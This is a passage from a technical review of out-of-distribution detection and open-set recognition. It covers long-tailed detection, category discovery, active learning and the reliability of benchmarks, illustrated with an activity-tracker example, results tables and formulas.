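| With the two training losses | 9.9% | 45.2% | 76.3% |
| With logit adjustment as well | 28.1% | 51.1% | 75.6% |

The outlier class accounts for most of the improvement in rejection, and logit adjustment for most of the improvement on rare classes. In this experiment the adjustment did not make rejection worse. But the system still accepted three-quarters of unknown images, and the averages do not show whether more of them were assigned to rare classes.

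### Results from 2025 and 2026

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, build on both methods. They vary the contrastive constant $t$ with class size and the stage of training. They also sort candidate outliers by whether the network scores them as more like common classes, more like rare ones, or equally like both. The network trains on a mixture at first, then only on outliers equally like both for the final quarter of training.

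Their comparison on ImageNet-LT includes SOFL, an older method that sorts outliers into several extra classes and does nothing special for rare ones:

| Method | AUROC | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SOFL | 76.2% | 38.8% |
| PASCL | 68.6% | 45.3% |
| COCL | 72.1% | 42.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | 78.9% | 46.2% |

SOFL detected unknown images better than PASCL or COCL but was less accurate on known ones. Feng and colleagues' system did better than all three on both measures, although its accuracy on rare classes was still only 30.7%. When it is set to catch 95% of unknown images, it also rejects 73% of known ones. Unknown classes that resemble the known ones remain especially difficult to detect. With long-tailed CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, the system's AUROC was 63.1%, less than one point above PASCL's.

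On long-tailed CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.5% for their method and 91.7% for COCL. Miao and colleagues had reported 93.3% for COCL with a different collection of training outliers, so some of the new method's lead may come from the choice of outliers.

For medical images, Anudeep and Sundaresan train three classifiers on shared features, with $\tau$ set to 0, 1 and 2. The first favours common classes and the third strongly favours rare ones. The system averages their probabilities to choose a label. A fourth classifier learns only to tell known images from outliers, and the system averages its output with the probabilities that the other three assign to outliers. Anudeep and Sundaresan report mean reductions in FPR95 of 8.45% on retinal photographs, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue slides, compared with the best earlier methods. Averaging makes the system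 less dependent on a single value of $\tau$, but it also reduces the influence of the classifier that is best at recognising rare classes.

*Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* also uses information shared between examples. Its method links images in a graph based on their features from a pretrained network, then refines each image's features using those of its neighbours. The paper reports that this improves both out-of-distribution detection and results on rare classes.

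### When unknown inputs outnumber a rare class

Benchmarks with equal numbers of test images per class make labels for rare classes look more reliable than they would be in use. Suppose an activity tracker labels 80% of ski runs correctly and logs 10% of trips from unknown activities as skiing. In a test with 100 ski runs and 100 unknown trips, 80 of the 90 "skiing" labels (89%) are correct.

Suppose one trip in a thousand is a ski run and, as in the earlier estimate, 1.2% of trips belong to unknown activities. Ten thousand trips then include 10 ski runs and 120 unknown trips. The tracker labels eight ski runs correctly and logs 12 unknown trips as skiing, so only 40% of its "skiing" labels are right, even if it never mislabels a walk or a drive. For 80% to be right, it could log at most two of the 120 unknown trips as skiing.

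The maker could require a higher score for "skiing" than for "driving", but this would reject more real ski runs. The maker could instead treat skiing as unknown, as Guha Roy and colleagues did with rare skin conditions. The tracker could then reject ski runs and bicycle rides without having to tell them apart, but it could never log a ski run.

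## How is a missing class discovered and added?

To add a class, a classifier's maker has to notice inputs that fit no known class, collect them, name the new class and extend the classifier. Extending it can take as little as computing one average. Discovering the class is harder, because rejected inputs usually include odd examples of known classes, and the classifier may confidently assign examples of the missing class to a known one.

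### From rejected trips to a new label

In 2015, a year before OpenMax, Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open World Recognition*, defined the whole cycle as *open-world recognition*. For the tracker, it has four steps:

1. **Reject.** The tracker withholds a label from any trip that is too far from every known class.
2. **Collect.** The maker stores the rejected trips until there are enough to learn from.
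3. **Label.** People examine the trips and name a new activity, "cycling".
4. **Extend.** The maker adds "cycling" to the classifier without losing "walking" or "driving".

Open-set recognition stops after the first step, detecting that an input belongs to an unknown class. The fourth step, adding the new class to the classifier, is difficult for an ordinary network because retraining on everything takes time, and training only on the new class can reduce accuracy on the old ones.

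Their method, *Nearest Non-Outlier*, avoids retraining. It represents each class by the average $\mu_i$ of its training examples and gives an input $x$ a score that falls steadily with distance (leaving out a constant that is the same for every class):

$$f_i(x) = 1 - \frac{\lVert W^\top x - W^\top \mu_i \rVert}{\tau}$$

The matrix $W$, learned from the initial classes, determines which features matter. The method picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if no score is above zero.

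Suppose $W$ leaves speed and pedal strokes unchanged and $\tau$ is 40. A bicycle ride at 30 km/h with 80 strokes a minute is 80 units from the driving average, so its driving score is −1. Its walking score is even lower, so the tracker rejects it. After people label some rides, the maker adds their average to the list as "cycling", perhaps 20 km/h and 80 strokes a minute. The same ride is now 10 units from the cycling average and scores 0.75. Its walking and driving scores have not changed, whereas adding a class to a softmax would have changed every probability.

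To choose $\tau$, Bendale and Boult hid some training classes and treated them as unknown. They then learned $W$ from 200 ImageNet classes, which took 22 hours, and added 300 more classes just by computing averages. In a test with those 500 classes and 500 unknown ones, accuracy was almost 74% higher than with an ordinary nearest-average classifier. The comparison favors their system because the ordinary classifier could not reject anything, so it got every unknown image wrong. The experiment also supplied correct labels for each added class, regardless of which images the system had rejected, so it tested rejection and extension but not the full cycle.

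### Sorting a mixed batch

With $\tau$ at 40, the tracker also rejects a motorway drive at 120 km/h, because it is 90 units from the driving average. The maker's batch therefore contains bicycle rides, fast drives and perhaps a few swims. Clustering can group similar trips before anyone looks at them.

The method in *Reason and Discovery* (2025) clusters only the inputs it has rejected. *Generalized category discovery* instead clusters all the unlabelled inputs, using the labelled ones as a guide, so it can find bicycle rides that the tracker had accepted as drives.

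Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Category Discovery*, introduced this task along with a method for it. They start with an image network pretrained without labels and adjust its features using two contrastive losses:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{all}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{labelled}}$$

$L_{\text{all}}$ makes two altered copies of the same image similar to each other and different from other images, so it needs no labels. $L_{\text{labelled}}$ makes images from the same known class similar. With $\lambda = 0.35$, the unlabelled part has the greater weight. They then sort the images with a modified version of *k-means* clustering:

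1. Choose the total number of classes, $k$.
2. Place one centre at the average of each known class's labelled examples. Place the remaining centres among the unlabelled examples, spread far apart.
3. Assign each unlabelled example to its nearest centre, but keep every labelled example in its own class.
4. Move each centre to the average of its members, and repeat from step 3 until the groups stop changing.

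For the tracker, the third centre would settle among the trips with pedalling. The motorway drive is 90 units from the driving centre and 128 from the cycling centre, so it joins the drives, even though the distance threshold had rejected it. The new group has only a number until a person examines it and names it "cycling".

#### Estimating the number of new classes

Vaze and colleagues choose $k$ by running ordinary k-means with different values and keeping the one whose clusters best match the labelled examples. With two clusters, the tracker's walks and drives would end up together because pedalling separates trips more than speed does, so only one of the two known activities could match a cluster. With three clusters, both would match. A fourth cluster that split town drives from motorway drives would make the match worse again.

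But a fourth cluster might instead split road cycling from mountain biking. Every labelled trip would still match, so the method could not determine whether three or four clusters was better. There may be no single right answer, since cars, for example, can be grouped by manufacturer, model or variant. Vaze and colleagues argue that the known labels set the level of detail.

Their estimate was correct for CIFAR-100 (100 classes), too high for a set of 200 bird species (231) and too low for a set of 683 plant species (520). Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, used the same approach and overestimated the number of new bird and car classes by 12% to 39%. The overestimates did not consistently reduce accuracy on the new classes. In *RaGCD* (2026), which combines colour images with 3D data, accuracy was highest when the number of classes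 was correct. Even if accuracy does not fall, an overestimate creates extra work for a person who has to name, for example, 136 clusters for 98 new classes.

### How well does discovery work?

Researchers report accuracy separately for known and new classes because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. A common error is to assign examples of new classes to known ones, and the standard way of scoring can hide it.

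Cluster numbers have no meaning of their own, so the standard score pairs outputs with true classes in whatever way gives the highest accuracy. Many recent methods, however, have outputs that training has already tied to known classes. Suppose a tracker puts seven drives and 46 bicycle rides under "driving", and 44 drives and five rides under a new activity. Only 12 of the 102 trips are right. The standard score would pair "driving" with cycling and the new activity with driving, and count 90 as right. (The numbers come from an example by Wang and colleagues.)

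Their alternative keeps the meaning of known labels fixed and pairs only the new outputs with new classes. The table gives results for GET, a discovery method built on CLIP, with and without two training losses that they propose:

| Images | GET: known | GET: new, standard score | GET: new, fixed labels | With added losses: known | With added losses: new, fixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 92.3% | 74.6% | 70.8% | 90.0% | 77.6% |
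| Birds | 76.9% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft | 67.7% | 58.2% | 55.7% | 65.3% | 58.4% |
| Plants | 78.5% | 41.1% | 17.1% | 63.1% | 43.9% |

The accuracies on known classes also use fixed labels. Of seven versions of discovery methods tested on the plants, GET ranked first for new classes under the standard score but fourth with fixed labels. The two scores agreed on easier data, such as a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where GET was 95.7% accurate on known classes and 92.0% on new ones. On the full thousand classes, another method, SimGCD, was 85.1% accurate on known classes and 43.4% on new ones, even with the added losses.

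One of the added losses penalises the network if the share of probability it gives to new classes differs from the estimated share of new inputs. The other pushes the new classes' weights apart. On the plants, the two losses made new classes much easier to find but reduced accuracy on known ones by 15 points. The calculation also used the benchmark's figure for the fraction of known-class images that have labels, which is half. When SimGCD had to estimate this fraction on the plants, its accuracy on new classes fell from 43.6% to 32.7%, still far above the 12.6% without the losses.

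CLIP may have seen these cars and birds in pretraining, so discovering a class that was absent from it could be harder.

Discovery may also have to continue as more classes appear. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tests this over five rounds and measures how much a system forgets separately from how much it discovers. Its method improves overall accuracy by 1.3% to 1.7% on three datasets.

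### Which inputs should people label?

Labelling more examples of walking and driving does little to help a classifier discover a missing class such as cycling. In *RaGCD*, labelling 90% of the known-class examples instead of 10% raised overall accuracy from 84.8% to 91.0%, but mainly by improving recognition of the known classes.

If clustering has worked, people can check a sample from each cluster instead of every trip. The sample should be large enough to reveal trips that don't belong. If a fifth of the trips in a "cycling" cluster were something else, a random sample of five would still contain only bike rides 33% of the time, compared with 1% for a sample of twenty.

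*Active learning* chooses examples for people to label, typically those the classifier is least certain about. When the unlabelled data contain unknown classes, people can waste effort labelling inputs that do not help the classifier with the known classes. Lyu and Beksi (2026) found in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* that choosing uncertain images could work worse than choosing at random.

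Their system first computes an energy for each unlabelled image, with low energy meaning "familiar", and discards those above a threshold. A second network ranks the rest by

$$U(x) + \beta E(x)$$

where $U$ is the entropy of the softmax shares, $E$ is that network's energy, and $\beta$ is 0.1. People label the top-ranked images, both networks train again, and the process repeats. To train the filter without labelled unknowns, the system treats the 5% of unlabelled images with the highest energy as probably unknown. It classified known classes more accurately than all the other methods tested, on three image datasets and one of 3D shapes. Without the filter, it did worse than random choice.

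Filtering out high-energy trips helps improve "walking" and "driving", but it discards the trips that might reveal "cycling". A maker who wants to find missing classes could reverse the filter and send people the highest-energy trips to label. A sensible budget would cover both kinds of trip, since the tracker also needs examples of unusual drives.

### Assistants that learn a user's own concepts

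An assistant that learns personal concepts, such as one particular dog, must decide during a conversation whether something is new, without sending a batch of examples to annotators. *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization* (Hong, Lang and colleagues, 2026) presents TAME-O, an assistant that creates its own records of such concepts.

When a user shows it a picture, TAME-O compares the picture and the accompanying text with its stored memories of each concept. Recent memories count more, because a puppy grows and people change their clothes. If a concept has $N$ memories, a memory $a$ steps older than the newest has weight

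$$e^{-\lambda a/N}$$

With ten memories and $\lambda = 1$, the oldest has 41% of the weight of the newest. TAME-O gives the closest matches and the recent conversation to a multimodal language model, which either picks an existing concept or declares a new one.

Hong and colleagues tested this on 450 exchanges about 45 pets, objects and people, including groups of three pets of the same breed. TAME-O identified the concept correctly in 71.5% of exchanges, compared with 31.6% for an earlier assistant they had adapted to use a simple similarity threshold. When TAME-O used a threshold instead of the language model's judgement, its accuracy fell to 46.3%.

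The assistant mixes up two dogs' histories if it mistakes a new dog for one it knows. It can also mistake a known dog for a new one, which splits the dog's history between two records. Hong and colleagues call this *concept fission*. Their accuracy measure counts either record as correct, so it misses much of this problem. TAME-O periodically merges similar records, which reduced the fission rate at the end of the test from 22.0% to 13.8%. By their formula, the lower rate still implies about 56 surplus records for 45 concepts.

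### When the missing class never reaches the batch

If the tracker accepts every bicycle ride as a drive, people will find no rides by labelling the rejected trips. Labelling uncertain trips does not help either if the tracker is confident that the rides are drives. The maker could instead check a random sample of accepted trips. If one in 200 trips labelled "driving" is a bicycle ride, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of 500 has a 92% chance.

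People can search more efficiently if they have some idea of what the label set leaves out. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) asked people to find cases that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more for mistakes the classifier made with greater confidence. The participants found many confident errors that ordinary checks had missed, and these tended to form coherent groups. A tester paid to fool the tracker would probably try a bicycle soon. But such a search does not measure how common an error is, and it can miss activities that no tester thinks of.

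Finding the rides is not enough if the network's features do not include pedalling. Suppose $W$ keeps only speed, and the maker adds a cycling average of 20 km/h next to the driving average of 30 km/h. The tracker still labels a bicycle ride at 30 km/h "driving", and it now also labels drives at 20 km/h "cycling".

Clustering has the same weakness, and training on known labels can make it worse. Vaze and colleagues clustered CIFAR-100 images using features from three versions of their network:

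| Training after pretraining | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| Labelled images only | 72.2% | 35.0% |
| Labelled and unlabelled images | 78.3% | 56.6% |

On one dataset, training on labelled images alone improved results for the known classes but worsened them for the new ones. On the other, which contained plant images, it improved both slightly. Adding the unlabelled images improved results for known and new classes on both datasets. The tracker's maker should therefore train the features on all the recordings before clustering them, so that pedalling can affect the groups even though no label depends on it.

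## How far can reported detection rates be trusted?

A published detection rate depends on the unknown inputs in the test as well as on the detector, and changing those inputs can affect the rate more than changing the detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives results for one ImageNet classifier on 15 collections of supposedly unknown images. With the best of 21 detection methods for each collection, FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on plants to 65.0% on the hardest images. Several older collections also contain many pictures of known classes, so some answers counted as errors are correct. Even with an accurate rate, a user can't predict how many alarms will be right without knowing how common unknown inputs are.

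### One network on near and far unknowns

OpenOOD is a widely used set of tests for detection methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that most test sets in earlier research contained far unknowns, and it reports results for near and far unknowns separately. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard (the "hard" classes of Vaze and colleagues) and NINCO. The far sets are iNaturalist plants, textures, and OpenImage-O, a general photograph collection.

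Long and colleagues ran ten methods on all five sets with the same trained network. The table gives AUROC for four of the methods. SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), adjusts the network's features and then computes an energy score.

| Detection score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | OpenImage-O (far) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
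|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 72.1% | 80.2% | 84.8% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.9% | 83.8% | 96.0% |
| GradNorm | 72.8% | 73.6% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| SCALE | 77.2% | 85.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% |

SCALE was the best of the ten methods on every set, but other rankings depended on which unknowns were used. The nearest-neighbour score came third on textures and last on SSB-hard. The largest softmax probability was the worst of the ten when averaged over the far sets, but it beat six of the other nine when averaged over the near sets. A researcher who tested only on far unknowns could conclude that almost any newer method improves on it.

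The images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are harder still. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures and left 2,597 without a label. Two annotators examined each of these, with a third joining to settle disagreements, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the thousand classes. One was a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". One classifier had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these pictures and 16.9% on NINCO. Sampling error is under four percentage points, so the small number of images can't explain the gap.

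But someone had once mistaken each of these pictures for an ImageNet class, so the 65.0% is no better a guide to how an ordinary camera app would perform than the 1.2% on plants. Every figure is also somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best method for that set, while a designer has to choose a method before knowing what the unknowns will be.

Researchers can instead let the application determine the unknowns. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, treated four types of epileptic seizure as known because at least 12 patients had each type, and four rarer types as unknown. They also tested the known types on patients whose recordings were not used in training. The best of seven detection scores had an AUROC of 66%. When they instead left one of the four more common types out of training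 and used it as the unknown, every score was between 54% and 58%, barely better than guessing. Only 17 patients had the rarer seizures, so the 66% is imprecise, but it is far below the usual results on photographs.

### Known classes among the "unknown" images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as known if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases:

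| Supposedly unknown images | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (living things) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a supposedly unknown category overlaps with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps are incidental. Photographs of table knives, for example, often include a plate, which is an ImageNet class. Comparing lists of class names can catch some overlaps between categories but none of the incidental ones.

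These images can reverse a comparison between detectors. Suppose 57% of a test set shows known classes. Detector A accepts 90% of those images and 10% of the truly unknown ones, while detector B accepts 60% and 30%. A is better on both counts, but the test records every acceptance as an error:

$$\text{A: } 0.57 \times 0.9 + 0.43 \times 0.1 = 56\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.57 \times 0.6 + 0.43 \times 0.3 = 47\%$$

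Reported detection rates can be misleading when test images labeled as unknown also contain a known class. One such image showed a flying fox, the unknown class, with oranges, a known class, behind it. A strong network confidently answered "orange", which counted as an error. A weaker network answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's recorded errors were images that showed a known class.

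A very low FPR95 can be a bad sign if some of the supposedly unknown test images show known classes. The best FPR95 on Places in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 25.3%, meaning that the detector accepted about a quarter of the images as known. If 59.5% of the images show known classes, it must have rejected at least 57% of those known-class images.

Some earlier results should be reexamined for the same reason. Huang and Li's average FPR95 rose from 17% to 77% as they increased the number of known classes from 50 to 1,000. Part of that rise may come from Places, one of their test sets, because more of its scenes would have contained a known class as the list grew. The 42-point rise on plants is more reliable, because few of those images show a known class. Vaze and colleagues found AUROC only five to six points lower on SSB-hard than on SSB-easy, but the easy set contains more known objects, so the real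 difference is probably larger.

Some users would reject the audit's definition. "Orange" is a correct answer to the picture of the flying fox if an app only has to suggest any suitable tag for a photograph. But a wildlife camera has to name the animal, so for that use the answer is an error and the picture belongs in the unknown set.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid the problem. They chose 64 classes outside ImageNet and checked all 5,879 images themselves. Such checks are hard. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* annotators found a known class in 197 of the 474 pictures that the earlier relabelling project had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class.

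NINCO also shows that a detector with a low average error can still fail on most images of a particular class. The detector with the lowest average error accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, often as bagels. The seals can be recognised, since a similar network trained on the 21,000-class version of ImageNet, which has a label for fur seals, identified 92% of them.

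Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 17 simple tests with artificial images, such as the plain black or white ones a camera might produce if something covered its lens. ViM, one of the better methods on natural images, accepted every white image as a known class when used with one network. With another network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image. The researchers recommend reporting results for each unknown class and listing failures on the artificial images separately, so that a good average doesn't hide them.

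### Which methods held up on larger tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested methods from both fields on the usual tests of each. They first used small images, mostly from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network scored by its largest logit averaged an AUROC of 94.4% on six OOD sets and 90.3% on four open-set tests. Outlier Exposure raised these averages to 98.6% and 93.6%. Methods that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other, which supports the view that the two fields study much the same problem.

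Outlier Exposure lost its lead on larger images. Wang and colleagues used ImageNet and collections of bird species, cars and aircraft, with easy and hard unknown classes chosen by their relation to the known ones. They tried two sources of training outliers: Places and YFCC15M, a broad collection of web photographs. ARPL+CS is the open-set method that learns what each class does not look like. The table gives AUROC, with easy unknowns first in each pair:

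| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 90.7% / 82.6% |
| ARPL+CS | 79.9% / 74.6% | 83.5% / 75.5% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
| Outlier Exposure, Places | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 88.4% / 79.2% |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to overlap between the features of the training outliers and those of the test unknowns on the small benchmarks. For larger datasets, they found it hard to collect outliers that cover the possible unknowns. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves outlier training out of its full ImageNet test because suitable images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find, and because no outlier-training method had yet succeeded there.

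Scale is only part of the explanation. With Places as outliers, the method slightly improved detection on ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes. It did worst on birds, where the unknowns are other birds. That fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks learned from web images to reject unknowns far from the known classes but not those near them.

The largest logit and the energy score were more dependable across the tests. Both benefit from the larger features that known inputs tend to produce, but that advantage depends on how the network was trained. When Wang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, a common technique that blends known images, the largest logit's average on the OOD sets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%, slightly below that of the largest softmax share.

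They also found that, at large scale, training methods with higher accuracy on known classes tended to be worse at detection. Vaze and colleagues had reported the opposite on ImageNet. Both findings can hold because the earlier study mainly compared network designs, while the later one compared a few training methods.

This study's overall averages are harder to use because they combine detection of unknown classes with detection of unfamiliar styles. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 86.7% for distinguishing ImageNet photographs from paintings and other renditions of the same objects. A museum that wants a painted dog labelled "dog" would count those detections as false alarms.

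### Are the unknowns detectable at all?

A low benchmark score could mean that the detection method is poor or that the network has discarded the information the method needs. Long and colleagues distinguish the two with their probe, the small classifier trained on a frozen network's features. They train it on half of a benchmark's unknown images and an equal number of ImageNet images, which takes about ten minutes on one GPU.

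On iNaturalist, the probe had an AUROC of 99.8% and the best detection score reached 97.9%, which leaves little room to separate good methods. On NINCO the figures were 93.6% and 85.2%. The gap was widest on SSB-hard, at 96.8% and 77.2%, so Long and colleagues consider that set especially worth studying. They advise caution with any benchmark on which even the probe does badly, since its unknowns may differ from the known classes only in ways the network has learned to ignore.

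The probe's scores may overstate how well missing classes can be detected. It also reached 66.5% on ImageNetV2, whose pictures all belong to known classes, so it can pick up differences that have nothing to do with missing classes. If 41.6% of SSB-hard's images show known classes, a probe that responded only to the absence of such classes would do no better than chance on those images, and its AUROC could not exceed about 79%. The probe reached 96.8%, so it must have used something else, possibly the unknown object beside the known one or a difference in how people collected the two sets of photographs.

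*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a different check on eight vision-language models, using the negative-label method, which rejects images that match words outside the query set. Average FPR95 was 74.6% with words from WordNet, 58.6% with names that a language model suggested as close relatives of each ImageNet class, and 13.8% with the true names of the unknown objects. The models could recognise most of these objects but, in the first two tests, lacked the right words to compare them with.

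Long and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should choose unknowns that differ from the known classes in ways the network learned to detect from its training labels. An unseen dog breed would then be a fair test for a network trained on ImageNet, which has many breeds, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class. This rule is reasonable for comparing detection methods, but it would be a poor way to judge a product. It would exclude the bicycle ride from the tracker's test because the tracker had never learned to detect pedalling.

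### Objects that nobody labelled

Detecting unknown classes is harder for object detectors, because one photograph can contain both known and unknown objects. Annotators draw boxes only around objects from the known classes. If bicycles are not among those classes, the detector learns to treat every bicycle in the training photographs as background.

*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) separates these known unknowns from objects that never appeared in training, which the detector has not learned to ignore. Standard datasets label neither kind, so when a detector makes a false positive, such as reporting a pedestrian where there is no labelled box, researchers can't tell which kind caused it.

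Suppose a detector for cars and pedestrians is trained on images of streets with many bicycles but no electric scooters. In a test with 500 bicycles and 20 scooters, it misclassifies 2% of the bicycles and half of the scooters as pedestrians. That makes 20 errors on 520 objects outside its two classes, or 4%. In a city with 500 scooters and 20 bicycles, the same detector would make about 250 errors, or 48%. The paper's remedy is to convert existing datasets so that objects absent from training have their own labels in the test.

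A detector that has learned to treat bicycles as background may be unable to report them as unknown. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that detectors easily confuse their background class with unknown objects. If the test annotations have no box around a bicycle, a detector that correctly reports an unknown object there is charged with a false positive.

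Errors can also accumulate when a detector labels new photographs for its own training. *Open-Set Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2022) reports that detectors confidently labelled unknown objects as known classes, and that the share of unknown objects mislabelled this way grew as training on those labels continued. Discarding low-confidence labels did not remove enough of these errors. The test set in *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) measures how often detectors mistake background clutter for known objects.

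### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10,000 recordings reach the tracker, and 100 of them come from unknown activities. Its threshold keeps 95% of known recordings, and its FPR95 is 50%:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known (9,900) | 9,405 | 495 |
| Unknown (100) | 50 | 50 |

The tracker raises 545 alarms, and 50 of them (9%) are right. In a benchmark with 5,000 recordings of each kind, the same detector would raise 2,750 alarms and be right about 2,500 of them, or 91%. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases. If $\pi$ is the share of unknown inputs, $F$ the share of these that the detector accepts and $T$ the share of known inputs it keeps, the share of alarms that are right is

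$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + (1-\pi)(1-T)}$$

Even a detector that caught all 100 unknown recordings at the same threshold would raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

The threshold's value depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Here it prevents 50 open-set errors and refuses 495 known recordings. If the tracker would have labelled all of those known recordings correctly, and refusing an unknown recording does no harm, the threshold is worthwhile only if an open-set error does at least about ten times as much harm as refusing a known recording. The tracker would have mislabelled some of the refused recordings anyway, so the threshold is slightly more useful than this estimate suggests.

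#### Including the share of unknowns in the decision

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a method, MPRisk, that accounts for the expected share of unknown inputs, $\beta$. MPRisk uses $\beta$ as the prior probability that an input is unknown, then updates it with the input's features. Suppose a recording's features are four times as common among unknown activities as among known ones. The recording then has an 80% chance of being unknown if $\beta$ is 50%, but about a 4% chance if $\beta$ is 1%.

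MPRisk then estimates the risk of the decision the system has already made. If $P_0$ is the probability that the input is unknown and $P_j$ the probability of known class $j$, accepting the input as class $\hat{c}$ carries two risks, and rejecting it carries one:

$$\text{accept: } \; P_0 + \sum_{j \neq \hat{c}} P_j \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } \; 1 - P_0$$

If a recording has a 70% probability of being driving, 10% of being walking and 20% of being an unknown activity, logging it as a drive has a 30% risk of error and rejecting it has an 80% risk. MPRisk gives each kind of error its own weight. If accepting an unknown activity is five times as bad as any other error, the weighted risk of logging a drive is $5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1$, compared with 0.8 for rejecting the recording. MPRisk leaves the original decision in place and ranks decisions by risk so that people can check the riskiest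 first.

A fourth term covers rejections of poor-quality inputs. A blurred photograph of an enrolled person may look unlike everyone in the gallery, so $P_0$ is high and the rejection seems safe. MPRisk assigns a higher risk to the rejection when the features are too vague to identify anyone in particular.

HolUE, the group's earlier method, starts by measuring how far the evidence has moved the probabilities from their prior values. This measure can rank decisions in the wrong order. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely known people. An input split evenly between two of them has an entropy of 0.69, while one with 60% for a single person and the rest spread over the other 99 has an entropy of 2.5. Entropy makes the second input look much less certain, but choosing the most likely person is wrong 40% of the time for the second and 50% for the first. On questions from Yahoo Answers, the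 uncorrected measure misordered 81% of pairs containing one right and one wrong decision. HolUE therefore needs an extra model to correct it.

Across nine benchmarks, MPRisk was best or tied for best at every image and audio setting and at most text settings. Its weights were chosen using validation data, so they suit later use only if the mix of errors stays similar. The model also assumes that unknown identities are spread evenly through the feature space, which is more accurate for far unknowns than for near ones. For example, bicycle rides with the same features as drives get a low $P_0$ unless $\beta$ is very high.

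The tracker's maker could use the earlier Good-Turing estimate of 1.2% for $\beta$, provided that the log is a random sample of customers' trips.

### Which measure suits which use?

AUROC and FPR95 can give opposite rankings of which unknowns are harder. For the classifier with results on 15 collections, the best AUROC was 84.2% on the new *Fi-ImageNet-1k* images and 83.3% on one older set, ImageNet-1K-OOD, which makes the new images look very slightly easier. But the best FPR95, where lower is better, was 65.0% on the new images and 48.2% on the older set, so by that measure the new images look harder.

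| Use | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing methods before choosing a threshold | AUROC for each unknown class, with near and far classes separate |
| Labelling inputs automatically | Share of unknown inputs accepted at the planned threshold, and accuracy on known inputs after rejection |
| Sending alarms to people | Number of alarms and share that are right, at the expected share of unknown inputs |
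| Searching for enrolled people in a crowd | Share of enrolled people missed at a fixed, low rate of false matches |
| Choosing which decisions to check | Share of errors found as people check more of the riskiest decisions |

The 95% in FPR95 is a convention. If the maker's staff can check 50 alarms for every 10,000 recordings, the tracker must accept more than 99.5% of known recordings, and the maker needs to know how many unknown ones the tracker also accepts at that threshold. The maker should set the threshold with recordings from people whose data the tracker did not train on, as Bakhtiarvand and colleagues did with patients. Recordings from people in the training data tend to get higher scores, so a threshold based on them could reject far too many recordings from new customers.
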